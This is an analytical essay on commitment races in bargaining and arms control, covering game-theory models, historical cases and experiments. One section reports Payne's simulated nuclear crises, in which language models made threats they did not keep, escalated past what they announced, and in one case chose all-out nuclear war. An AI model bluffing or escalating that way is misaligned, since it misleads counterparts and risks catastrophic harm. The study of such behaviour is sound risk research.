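In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two states with missiles, a state that commits to "I cooperate if you do" gets 3, and so does its rival. But the state could offer less. Suppose it commits to fuelling its missiles with probability x if the rival leaves its own unfuelled, and to fuelling them for certain if the rival doesn't. A rival that complies gets 3 with probability 1 − x and 0 otherwise. A rival that refuses gets 1. It therefore does at least as well by complying as long as

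3(1 − x) ≥ 1,

which means that x can be as high as 2/3. The leader's payoff is

3(1 − x) + 5x = 3 + 2x,

so it wants x to be as high as the rival will bear. At x = 2/3, the leader gets about 4.33 and the rival gets 1, which is what the rival would have had with no agreement at all. The leader has taken the whole gain from cooperation.

Each state would now much rather lead than follow. Suppose that if neither makes a lopsided offer, they settle on equal terms worth 3 to each. A state that makes a lopsided offer gets 4.33 if its rival hasn't committed. If its rival has already made the same offer, neither state meets the other's condition, so both fuel their missiles and get 1. Complying with the rival's offer would also have been worth only 1, so a state loses nothing by committing without checking whether its rival already has, like the seller in Schelling's house sale. If both states reason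 this way, each gets 1 instead of 3.

A leader might prudently ask for less, since a rival that gains nothing by complying has little reason to comply. At x = 1/2 the leader gets 4 and the rival gets 1.5. Leading is still far better than following, although a state in a clash would now get 0.5 less than it could have had by complying.

This offer contains a demand, because it would give the leader most of a gain that the rival could have expected to share. It doesn't look like an ultimatum, since the leader promises some restraint and a refusal would only leave both states in the situation they were already in. A government makes a similar demand when it offers to dismantle a third of its missiles if its rival dismantles all of them.

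### Holding out for better terms

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly all cooperation between states begins with a dispute of this kind. There are many ways to write an arms or trade treaty, and states must choose one before they can start keeping it. He models this in two phases. In the first, two states choose between two agreements. Each prefers a different one, and they go without the benefits until one of them gives way. In the second, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which any detected violation ends cooperation permanently.

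Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, and this is true of the second phase. Let r be the rate at which a state discounts future payoffs and Δ the time it takes the other side to detect cheating. Say that a state gets z a year from the agreement, a a year while it cheats undetected, and −c a year without cooperation. It keeps the agreement if

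rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

A patient state has a low r, so it is less tempted to cheat. The condition also limits how lopsided an agreement can be, because a state with a small z loses less by breaking it.

In the first phase, patience has the opposite effect. Suppose each state loses 5 a year until they agree. After that, the state that got its preferred terms gains 1 a year and the other gets 0. If both discount the future at 10% a year, the better terms are worth 10 in total. Holding out means losing 5 a year, so it is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to give way. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, each side gives way at a rate of 0.5 per year, and agreement takes an average of one year. If the discount rate is only 2%, the better terms are worth 50. Each side then gives way at a rate of 0.1 per year, and agreement takes an average of five years.

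Fearon finds the same effect when each state knows how much it loses without an agreement but not how much its rival loses. If the better terms are again worth 1 a year more and each state loses between 1 and 2 a year, then at a 10% discount rate a state that loses 1.5 a year holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.25 holds out for about nine. At a 5% rate, both hold out twice as long.

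So far this is a contest of waiting, since neither state can bind itself to its preferred terms. If one could, its rival would gain nothing by holding out and would accept the worse agreement at once. In the example with a 10% discount rate, the first to commit would get 10 and the other would get 0. In the waiting contest, each state expects no more than it would get by giving way on the first day, which is also 0. Both would therefore race to commit. The gain from committing first grows with the life of the agreement, so the incentive to race would be especially strong if the terms of restraint were built into machines and nobody could renegotiate them later.

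The long delays depend on there being only two possible agreements. Most bargaining models predict immediate agreement when states can offer compromises and know each other's position. Fearon notes that when states are unsure of each other's position, the models differ on whether patience causes delay.

His historical cases suggest that the problem is real. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in a treaty in 1972, satellites could check compliance. The main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles would count, and how many missile defences each side could have and where. In 1955, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production forever, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. He was willing to pay for an arms race while he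 waited for better terms.

Fearon uses these cases as illustrations and doesn't test his argument systematically. He also points out that states seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they don't think they can enforce. Records of negotiations can therefore make disputes over terms look more important than they are, compared with the fear of cheating.

### Agreements that need everyone's consent

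Disputes over terms can be worse with more than two parties. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, each member of a committee can try to commit to a minimum share, and then a member chosen at random proposes a division. Suppose three countries can share a gain of 90 from a treaty that all must accept, and each round of delay reduces the gain by 10%. If each commits to a minimum of 30, they can agree at once.

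But commitments sometimes fail. A country whose commitment has failed will accept 27, because 30 in the next round is worth only 27 today. The country making the proposal keeps the 3 that this saves. Another country could try to capture the 3 by committing to 33. If its own commitment holds, it gains 3 when it isn't the proposer and at least one of the others' commitments fails. It loses 3 when both of the others' commitments hold, because there is then no agreement in that round. If each commitment holds with probability ρ, the larger demand is worthwhile when

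⅔(1 − ρ²) > ρ²,

or when ρ is below about 63%. The three moderate demands are then no longer stable.

The treaty can stall even if commitments are more reliable than this, because the equilibrium with the most aggressive demands still exists. In that equilibrium, the countries agree only in rounds where at most one commitment holds. If each commitment holds half the time, three countries agree in 50% of rounds, five in 19% and ten in about 1%.

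The result is very different if two votes out of three are enough. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it makes a deal with whichever country demands less. A country that insists on 40 is left out in favor of one that insists on 39, and this undercutting continues until nobody insists on more than 27. The countries agree in the first round. The proposer gets 63, one of the others gets 27 and the third gets nothing, but each country's expected share is 30 before they know who will propose. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that delay disappears in a committee of any size as long as it does not require unanimity.

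Under unanimity, making the commitments one after another wouldn't reliably solve the problem. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), an earlier version with slightly different rules, reports that three players who commit in turn can be sure of immediate agreement only if each commitment holds at least 47% of the time. Under those rules, the threshold is 50% when they commit simultaneously.

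Governments seem to use these tactics. Finland and Sweden needed every member's consent when they applied to join NATO in 2022, and observers interpreted Turkey's public objections as an attempt to extract concessions.

Majority voting would be hard to adopt for arms control, however. In the model, a majority can impose its decision on the country it leaves out, but in practice a majority of states usually can't disarm the rest, and a treaty without the best-armed state may protect nobody. The pledge against destroying satellites spread quickly because it didn't need the consent of Russia, China or India, but without their consent it didn't restrain them.

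### The rush before a freeze

When two sides expect to commit to restraint, they can also hurry to do what the commitment will forbid. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles, and either could build 20 more at a cost of 10. A lead of 20 missiles is worth 2 a year to the state that has it and harms its rival by the same amount. Normally the rival would catch up within a year, so the lead would be worth at most 2, less than the missiles cost to build.

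Now suppose they agree to freeze their numbers for ten years, starting in six months. A lead when the freeze starts would last all ten years and be worth 20. If only one state builds, it gains 10 after paying for the missiles, and its rival loses 20. If both build, each loses 10. Each state does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build. In this example, any freeze of more than five years causes a rush to build.

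The two states could avoid this by freezing their numbers at the level of some past date. But that doesn't work for a ban on tests, because nobody can take back what a state has learned from a test.

#### Nuclear testing in 1958

In 1958 the United States announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons on 1 November if the Soviet Union also refrained. The number of tests that year was more than twice that of the year before, according to the Arms Control Association:

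| Country | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 |
| Britain | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 55 | 116 | 0 |

There is good evidence that the deadline caused part of the American increase. *Operation Hardtack II, 1958*, an official history (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), reports that President Eisenhower approved an accelerated series on 28 August so that it would finish before the moratorium. An earlier plan had included 14 of the explosions. The accelerated plan had 32, and officials later added six more. The United States set off 37 devices in the 49 days from 12 September to 30 October, with as many as four in one day. One more was due on 31 October, but crews lowered it from its balloon and disarmed it after midnight because the blast would have damaged a nearby town.

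The deadline explains only part of the increase. Without those 37 explosions, the United States would still have carried out 40 tests in 1958, eight more than in 1957. It conducted 35 of them in the Pacific between April and August, before Eisenhower approved the accelerated series. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the year's record partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. The count also overstates the size of the autumn series, since 18 of the 37 explosions were safety experiments with little or no nuclear yield.

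Soviet testing followed a similar pattern. After six months without testing, the Soviet Union carried out 19 tests between 30 September and 25 October, and two more in the first days of November. The dates alone don't show whether it was hurrying to test before the deadline, responding to the American tests or following its own schedule. British testing fell slightly that year, so the prospect of a moratorium didn't affect every nuclear power the same way.

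Premise 4 still holds in a narrow sense, because the superpowers were rushing to test, not to be the first to stop. But the case undermines the broader idea that restraint gives nobody a reason to hurry.

It also shows how much the choice of date can matter. A moratorium starting on 1 September would have prevented all 37 American and all 21 Soviet explosions that autumn. A state that has just finished testing benefits if a ban starts at once, while a rival that is about to begin benefits from a delay. If either state could fix the date irrevocably, each would want to do so before the other.

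### Two policies against bullying

Commitments meant only for protection can also conflict if the parties define terms differently. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems try to protect themselves from threats by making commitments after thinking briefly about game theory. They go to war because their definitions of bullying differ.

In the earlier example with 100 units of computing power, the first system's standard gives it 67 units and the second system 33, while the second system's standard gives them 50 each. Suppose a fight would leave both with nothing. If only the first system has committed to its standard, the second does better to accept 33 than to fight. If only the second has committed, the first does better to accept 50. Each system therefore gets 17 more units if it commits first than if the other does, so each would rather commit first, although neither wants more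 than it considers fair.

Neither system has as much to gain from leading as Schelling's buyer and seller do. If the first system expects to get 50 by waiting, it should commit without looking only if it thinks the chance that the second has already committed to its own standard is below 25%. For the second system, which expects 33 by waiting, the limit is about 33%. But a system that has never met a rival may well think the chance is below its limit. It may then commit early and discover the clash when neither can back down.

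The clash also depends on which system holds which standard. If they swapped standards, the first would ask for 50 and the second for 33, so both could get what they asked for with 17 units left over. So an agent that chooses its standard before it knows whom it will face can't tell whether that standard will cause a clash.

### What the commitment claims

These cases suggest sorting commitments by whether they claim a share of something the other side also wants and could otherwise expect to get, rather than by whether they are threats or restraint. Commitments that make such a claim give both sides a reason to commit first. Coercive threats make one by definition. Deterrent threats needn't if both sides agree on what each already holds, and conditional restraint needn't if its terms are equal.

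The wording of a pledge may therefore matter more than whether it is a pledge of restraint. A government that promises never to strike first asks nothing of its rival, but one that makes this promise only so long as its rival builds no missile defences is asking the rival to forgo them. A rival that wants those defences then has a reason to commit itself to building them before the promise takes effect.

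## What experiments with people and AI models show

In theory, a party that can bind itself to a demand should ask for almost everything. People in laboratory experiments rarely do, even when commitments are unbreakable and visible to everyone. This weakens premise 1, because someone who asks for only half gains little by asking first.

### Twelve euros to divide

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. The proposer suggested a division, and the responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the pair together gained 10 euros by agreeing.

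Each student played under one of three sets of rules:

- **No commitments.** The proposer made an offer and the responder took it or left it.
- **Responder commits.** The responder first fixed a minimum share, and the proposer saw this before making an offer.
- **Both commit.** Each fixed a minimum without knowing the other's, and both then saw the two figures before the proposer made an offer.

Under each set of rules, 96 students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in every round. Any division that broke a commitment counted as a failure to agree.

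If the students cared only about money, a responder who could commit would demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2, the same amount the proposer would get if bargaining broke down. The same should happen when both can commit, because the proposer does best to wait, see the responder's demand and offer exactly that. An even split is also an equilibrium under these rules, but a proposer with any doubt about the responder's demand would do better to wait. Without commitments, the proposer should take all 12 euros.

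No responder committed to 10 euros. The most common commitment was 6, an even split. Proposers in the games where nobody could commit were much greedier. By the later rounds, about 80% of them claimed 7 euros or more, compared with about 20% of responders in the games where only responders could commit. Yet the two groups were in almost the same position, since each could make the other side a final demand.

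When both sides could commit, nearly all the commitments in the last rounds were for 5 or 6 euros. Proposers committed although they had nothing to gain by it. Responders asked for about a third of a euro less than when they alone could commit. The opposite happens in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where each side tries to claim everything. The experiment doesn't test that model directly, though, because its commitments cost nothing and never failed.

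By the last round, responders who could commit were earning about 2.3 euros more than responders who couldn't. Proposers earned about the same under all three sets of rules, so the responders' extra money came from deals that would otherwise have fallen through. Agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when the responder could commit, and about 26 points more likely when both could. In the late rounds of both commitment games, the students wasted almost none of the money.

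Premise 1 is only half right about these students. Responders did better with a commitment than without one, but not at the proposers' expense. The result also counts against premise 2, since giving both sides the power to commit reduced breakdowns.

However, the students had 15 rounds in which to learn. When both could commit, agreement became about 2 percentage points more likely with each round, as they found out that others would also settle for half. Two governments in a crisis don't get that much practice. They may also disagree about what counts as half, which was clear to students splitting 12 euros.

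### Why the responders stopped at half

Chlaß and Miettinen think resentment explains the results better than a simple dislike of unequal outcomes, which should have restrained the proposers too. In one version of their account, a proposer becomes spiteful if the responder's commitment has ruled out an even split. Each euro the responder gets then feels to the proposer like a loss of θ euros, where θ is between 0 and 1.

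If the responder has committed to c, the proposer's payoff from agreeing is

12 − c − θc,

while refusing brings 2. The proposer therefore refuses whenever

c > 10/(1 + θ).

With θ = 2/3, any demand above 6 fails, so the responder should ask for 6.

A greedy proposer provokes the same resentment but can get away with more. Without commitments, a responder who gets an unequal offer of x values it at x − θ(12 − x). Refusing is worth −2θ, because the proposer still gets 2 euros. The responder accepts if

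x ≥ 10θ/(1 + θ),

which is 4 when θ is 2/3. The proposer can therefore keep 8. This fits the experiment, in which experienced responders set their minimum at about 4 on average when nobody could commit. The difference between keeping 8 and demanding 6 comes entirely from the 2 euros that the proposer gets if talks fail, which make it cheaper for the proposer to refuse than for the responder.

Chlaß and Miettinen's other explanation is that people care about having equal choices as well as equal money. A proposer can choose among a dozen divisions, while a responder can only say yes or no. A moderate commitment narrows this gap without leaving the proposer powerless. After the last round, the students answered a questionnaire about how they judge moral arguments. The researchers report that students who reasoned in terms of equal rights tended to behave roughly as this explanation predicts.

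A machine built only to maximize its owner's share would have neither motive. With θ = 0, the proposer accepts a demand for 10, and committing to that demand first earns as much as theory predicts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people than about automated bargaining, unless the machine's designers give it a human sense of fairness or its rival expects it to have one.

### How firmly people commit

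In the Jena experiment, every commitment was unbreakable. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2024), responders chose how binding their commitments would be. Before seeing an offer, a responder named a minimum and set a penalty she would pay if she later accepted less.

Suppose the responder demands 6 and sets a charge of 2 that she pays if she accepts less. If the proposer offers 5, she gets 3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so she will accept. Her demand is fully credible only if the charge is large enough to cancel what she would gain by accepting a lower offer.

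Proposers were more likely to concede to responders who committed firmly by setting the charge that high, as premise 1 implies, but fewer than 40% of responders did so. The rest kept the option of backing down.

Proposers could sometimes commit too. Chlaß and Miettinen report that responders committed in the same way whether or not they first learned what the proposer had committed to. Schelling's bargainers would have wanted to know whether the other side was already bound. If people pay little attention to this, a party that commits first may not get the concession it expects. The resulting clash between commitments would be less serious if both sides could still back down for a modest charge than if neither could back down at all.

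The Jena students did ask for less when the proposer had the power to commit, even though they couldn't see whether the proposer had used it.

Delegation can work as a commitment too. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people bargained through agents whose pay schemes the other side could see. Proposers and responders each benefited when they sent an agent, which supports Schelling's idea that a visible delegate can strengthen a demand. But the two sides never had to commit at the same time, so they didn't risk the kind of clash that premise 2 describes.

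### Moving first or waiting to see

All these experiments fixed the order of moves, but *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports one in which people could choose when to move. Its 144 participants played firms setting prices for 30 rounds. In the main version, a firm could set its price at once, without knowing its rival's choice, or wait and see any price the rival had already set. One firm had a cost of 2 per unit and the other a cost of 8.

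The demand and cost formulas give the following profits when both firms choose their best prices:

| Firm | Follows | Leads | Both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 186 | 182 | 181 |
| High-cost | 102 | 98 | 97 |

Each firm would rather follow than lead, so the game doesn't meet the test for a race. Both would still earn slightly more if one of them led than if neither did. Leading with a high price is therefore like making the first cut in military spending.

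Most participants waited. When the experimenters paired them at random in each round, the low-cost firm moved early 30% of the time and the high-cost firm 16% of the time. The low-cost firm moved early more often when it kept the same partner throughout:

| Who set a price early | Random partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 61% | 43% |
| Only the low-cost firm | 23% | 44% |
| Only the high-cost firm | 10% | 5% |
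| Both firms | 6% | 8% |

This supports premise 4 where it applies to restraint that a rival can exploit or benefit from without giving anything up. Nobody hurries to go first, and often nobody does. The study suggests that people also liked waiting because it reduced their uncertainty about the other firm. Since they had so little to gain by leading, a small dislike of uncertainty would be enough to make them wait.

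People behave differently when leading is more profitable than following. The same study summarises a 2005 experiment by Fonseca, Huck and Normann in which participants acting as firms with different costs chose how much to produce. Most committed early, as premise 2 predicts. But they most often chose the output that suits firms moving at the same time, not the larger output that suits a leader, which would have led to a collision. In the earlier example of two firms with no production costs, their choice would correspond to each firm making 4 units instead of 6.

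One reason for their caution may be that followers retaliate. In a 2002 experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann, in which firms had equal costs, some followers punished a rival that had chosen a leader's output. Only about 5% of the results matched the theory's predictions. Like the resentful proposers in Chlaß and Miettinen's account, these followers made a greedy first move less profitable than predicted.

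A participant who moves early in these games chooses to stay uninformed, as Bob does when he refuses to look at Alice's program in DiGiovanni's example. But the firms in these games could not penalise a rival for waiting to see their choice, so the preference for waiting in the price game is weak evidence about whether people or machines would look when looking made them easier to exploit.

### A rising power that can commit itself

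Patell and Guest's argument for restraint concerns a different choice, whether to attack a rival before it becomes too strong. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned a choice of this kind into a laboratory game in *Preventive Wars*. A rising power makes an offer, and a declining power either accepts it or fights. The rising power's chance of winning a fight then increases, and the two bargain again.

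The participants fought fewer preventive wars when the rising power could commit itself and when the shift in power was smaller. Communication and repeated dealings also reduced the number of wars. This is some evidence that early restraint can be beneficial when it calms a frightened rival, even where there is no race.

### Nuclear threats between language models

AI models may not favor even splits the way people do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

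In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its rival would do. It then announced its intentions and separately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Nuclear actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that would make them more extreme than the model intended.

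The models could attach conditional threats to their announcements, such as "if you do this, we will do that". Payne counted 285 of these threats. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats | 34 | 241 | 10 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
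| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The wins and losses exclude games that a model played against itself.

The 27% figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which made 85% of the threats. In games without a deadline, it often threatened and then held back, and its rivals learned to discount what it said. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. Once it reached the middle of the ladder, where nuclear weapons come into play, its actions went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Yet de-escalation followed 29% of Claude's threats, hardly more than the 27% for GPT-5.2. Gemini was the least predictable and the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack.

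GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game over mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn and reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was certain defeat. The deadline in an ultimatum may likewise push the target to attack instead of yielding. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

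A reputation for keeping one's word didn't reliably prevent escalation. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, but they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played one game, so the results show only that credibility can accompany either outcome.

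The threats in Payne's games were not commitments in Schelling's sense, because a model that had threatened to retaliate could do something else on the next turn, and its rival knew this. Schelling would expect such threats to have a low success rate, so the result can't refute premise 1, which concerns binding threats. To test the premise, an experimenter would have to let some models lock in a response and compare them with models that could only state their threats.

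There is also no figure for how often a rival de-escalated when it had not been threatened, so the 27% doesn't show whether threats helped, hurt or made no difference. The game discouraged yielding by rewarding the more extreme action with territory, and several scenarios included warnings that the models would lose their allies or their global standing if they backed down. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so de-escalation in these games only meant taking a less aggressive action than before.

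### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously if a machine will carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on.

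The experiment ran three times in Britain. In the two public surveys, each person read one of two versions. The members of parliament read both, in random order.

| Date and sample | Estimated chance of a Russian launch if NATO attacks | Support for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 800 members of the public | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No clear difference |
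| October 2024, 117 members of parliament | About 39% in both versions | 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The first survey fits the theory best. The automated threat seemed more credible, and the share of people strongly opposed to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported an attack, depending on the version. The wording may have contributed to these results, because one sentence stressed that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later surveys. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a clear effect on their support for an attack.

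The politicians' answers fit less well with the idea of a machine as a commitment device. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. In either case, automation would have helped the side making the threat without making the threat more believable.

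In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a launch by 12 points if NATO attacked, and of a mistaken launch by 13 points if NATO did not. If a machine seems to add the same danger whether or not NATO attacks, it increases fear without giving NATO more reason to hold back. Some respondents may still have wanted to avoid anything that could make matters worse. The politicians, by contrast, saw no greater risk of accidents with the automated system.

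These results give some support to the idea that automation could raise the leader payoff in premise 1, at least when the target is sure that the system exists and is switched on. The surveys gave respondents that certainty, but a real government would have to obtain it. The surveys also gave Britain no chance to commit first or to automate its own response, so they can't show whether such machines would start a race.

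### Threats between real states

Real crises have the stakes that surveys and games lack. In a 2017 book, the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann used statistics and historical cases to study nuclear coercion. They found little evidence, Schwartz and Horowitz report, that nuclear weapons help a state do more than defend itself. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nobody believes a state would launch a nuclear attack to achieve an offensive political aim.

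Sceptics of nuclear coercion often cite the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new line of control, but India fought. Like Russia in the survey, Pakistan was trying to use a nuclear threat to keep territory it had just seized. But Pakistan had no automatic launch system, so India was responding to a threat that Pakistan could still abandon.

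Records of past threats can also mislead, because the most effective threats may never have to be spoken. Suppose a powerful state has 100 disputes with its neighbours. In 60 of them, the neighbour gives way because it expects a threat. In the other 40, the state makes a threat, and the neighbour gives way in 12. A historian who counts only spoken threats will find a success rate of 30%, although fear of the state led neighbours to give way in 72 of the 100 disputes.

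The record can also make a state's power look more effective than it is, because a state may keep quiet when it expects a refusal. If it kept quiet for this reason in another 50 disputes, its power would have got results in only 72 of 150, or 48%. The historian can't tell from a list of spoken threats how many disputes of either kind are missing.

Even if threats always succeeded, that wouldn't show that states have a reason to hurry to make them. One would also need to know what the threatening state would have got if its rival had made a demand first. In the Jena experiment, researchers could compare students who had the power to commit with students who didn't. History seldom allows such a comparison, because states that make threats differ in many other ways from states that don't.

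## Is the race what makes automated commitment dangerous?

According to premise 5, automated commitment is dangerous because states hurry to commit first. We can test this by removing the hurry and seeing how much danger is left. If only one state can build a machine to carry out its threats, that state has nobody to race. It can think about its demand for as long as it likes, but it may still start a war.

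### A demand that the target refuses

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight when both could avoid the cost of war by agreeing on terms beforehand. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

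Part of Fearon's answer is that each state knows things the other doesn't. Suppose war would cost the state making a demand $30. It would cost the target anything from nothing to $50, with every figure equally likely, and only the target knows which. The target always accepts a demand for $50, because war can't be worth more to it than the $50 it keeps. A demand for $60 leaves it with $40, so it fights if war would cost it less than $10, which is true 20% of the time. The demander then gets a war worth $20. On average it can expect

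0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52,

which is better than a certain $50, and no other demand does better. So a patient state with no rival to beat would choose a one-in-five risk of war.

The demander can't find out what the target would accept by asking, because every target wants a smaller demand and so would say that it was ready to fight. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

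A state may also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. Japan might have changed their minds by revealing what its forces could do, but this would also have helped Russia prepare.

Automating the ultimatum lets the target see what the demander will do, but it doesn't solve this problem because the demander learns nothing about the target. The demander also can't back down if the target unexpectedly refuses.

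### How much the race adds

These figures are illustrative. Suppose an attempt to commit binds with probability 0.9. If only one side's demand binds, the other side refuses it 20% of the time, as in the example above, and conflict follows. If both sides' demands bind, conflict is certain.

When only one side can commit, the chance of conflict is

0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

Now let both sides commit, one after the other. The second sees whether the first has succeeded, and makes its own demand only if the first has failed. The chance of conflict is

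0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 19.8%.

If both commit without seeing what the other has done, it is

0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 84.6%.

When two sides commit in turn, they may well be racing, since each would rather commit first. Yet they fight barely more often than when only one side can commit. Almost all the extra danger comes from committing without seeing the other side's move, which also accounts for the 81% in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

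Haste can also lead to badly judged demands. If hurried demands are refused 30% of the time instead of 20%, two sides that commit in turn fight 30% of the time. In this example, poor judgment adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a fight, while committing blind adds about 65.

A race may cause the blindness, since a government that fears its rival will commit first may not wait to find out what the rival has done. But Alice and Bob, the bargainers in DiGiovanni's example, could prepare for years and still have reasons not to look at each other's programs. Two governments that kept their systems secret could make incompatible commitments just as easily without racing. More time would help only if they used it to find out about each other.

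Premise 5 therefore identifies one possible cause of the largest danger in the example, but it leaves out the 18% risk from a single ultimatum and several harms that don't depend on bargaining.

### False alarms and machines that nobody can stop

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions commitment races only in passing and gives more attention to extortion and overly rigid commitments. An automated threat may be credible only if no human can intervene, so a government that wants others to believe its threats has a reason to remove its own safeguards.

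An override also does little good if the operators defer to the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to stop it but trusted the system.

Suppose that each commitment that binds has a 5% chance of triggering an attack by mistake during its lifetime. Adding this to the earlier illustration gives:

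| Commitments | Chance of conflict without false alarms | Chance with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One side makes a demand | 18% | 22% |
| Two sides make demands in turn | 20% | 24% |
| Two sides make demands blindly | 85% | 85% |
| Two sides promise to defend an agreed border | 0% | 9% |

False alarms add least to the risk of war when the two sides commit blindly, because those sides are already so likely to fight. False alarms add most when two states have promised only to defend an agreed border. Neither state wants anything from the other or had any reason to commit first, so false alarms cause all of their wars.

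One mistake can also set off another. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, when an accident made a model's action more extreme than the one it had chosen, its rival saw the action but did not know it was accidental. An automated system on the other side would presumably respond as it would to a deliberate attack. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could spread through a network in this way.

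Speed makes chain reactions between automated systems harder to stop. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders contributed to the crash, though they apparently didn't cause it. The same could happen with automated weapons, even if governments had installed them slowly and carefully, because a race to commit is about how soon a state hands control to a machine, not how fast the machine then acts.

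A threat can work even if someone can stop the machine that carries it out. In the earlier example based on Schelling's formula, the target gives way to any threat with more than a 20% chance of being carried out. An operator who would cancel half of all strikes would still leave the chance above 20%, and might catch some false alarms. Removing the operator would make the strike more certain than is needed to make the target give way.

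#### Commitments that outlive their purpose

Suppose a state automates the defence of a strait that is worth 30 to it, when it would lose 20 by going to war. A new canal later reduces the strait's value to 5. The state would now rather lose the strait than fight, but the machine will fight anyway. This does no harm while rivals stay away, but it becomes dangerous if one of them sees that the strait is no longer worth a war and assumes that the state has switched the machine off.

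One remedy is to let someone cancel the commitment, but it is hard to say who should have that power. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), which studies AI agents in a simulated workplace, argues that it should depend on a person's standing in relation to the promise, not their rank. For a pledge of restraint, the natural choice is the rival it protects. Giving the target of a threat the same power wouldn't work, because the target would cancel the threat immediately. If the threat's owner could cancel it at will, the target would have less reason to believe it.

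### Threats that succeed

Counting only wars leaves out the harm done by threats that work. In the example based on Fearon's, the target gives in to the $60 demand in 80% of cases and keeps $40, which is $10 less than an even split would give it.

Better information could prevent war in this example and still leave the target worse off. If the demander knew exactly what war would cost the target, it could always demand the most the target would accept. They would never fight, but the target would get only $25 on average. When the demander has to guess, the target averages $41, even after allowing for the wars, so it has good reason to hide what war would cost it.

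Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Suppose the files are worth $10,000 to the victim, who thinks there is a 40% chance that paying will get them back. The victim will pay no more than $4,000. A hacker who could credibly commit to restoring the files could charge almost $10,000. The victim would get the files back, but the hacker would take nearly all the benefit, and the crime would become more profitable.

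There is no race in this kind of extortion, because the victim isn't trying to commit to anything. Hammond and colleagues expect that AI could make extortion cheaper and more common if its ability to attack computer systems improves faster than people's ability to defend them. They also point out that potential victims could protect themselves with commitments, such as a binding commitment never to pay.

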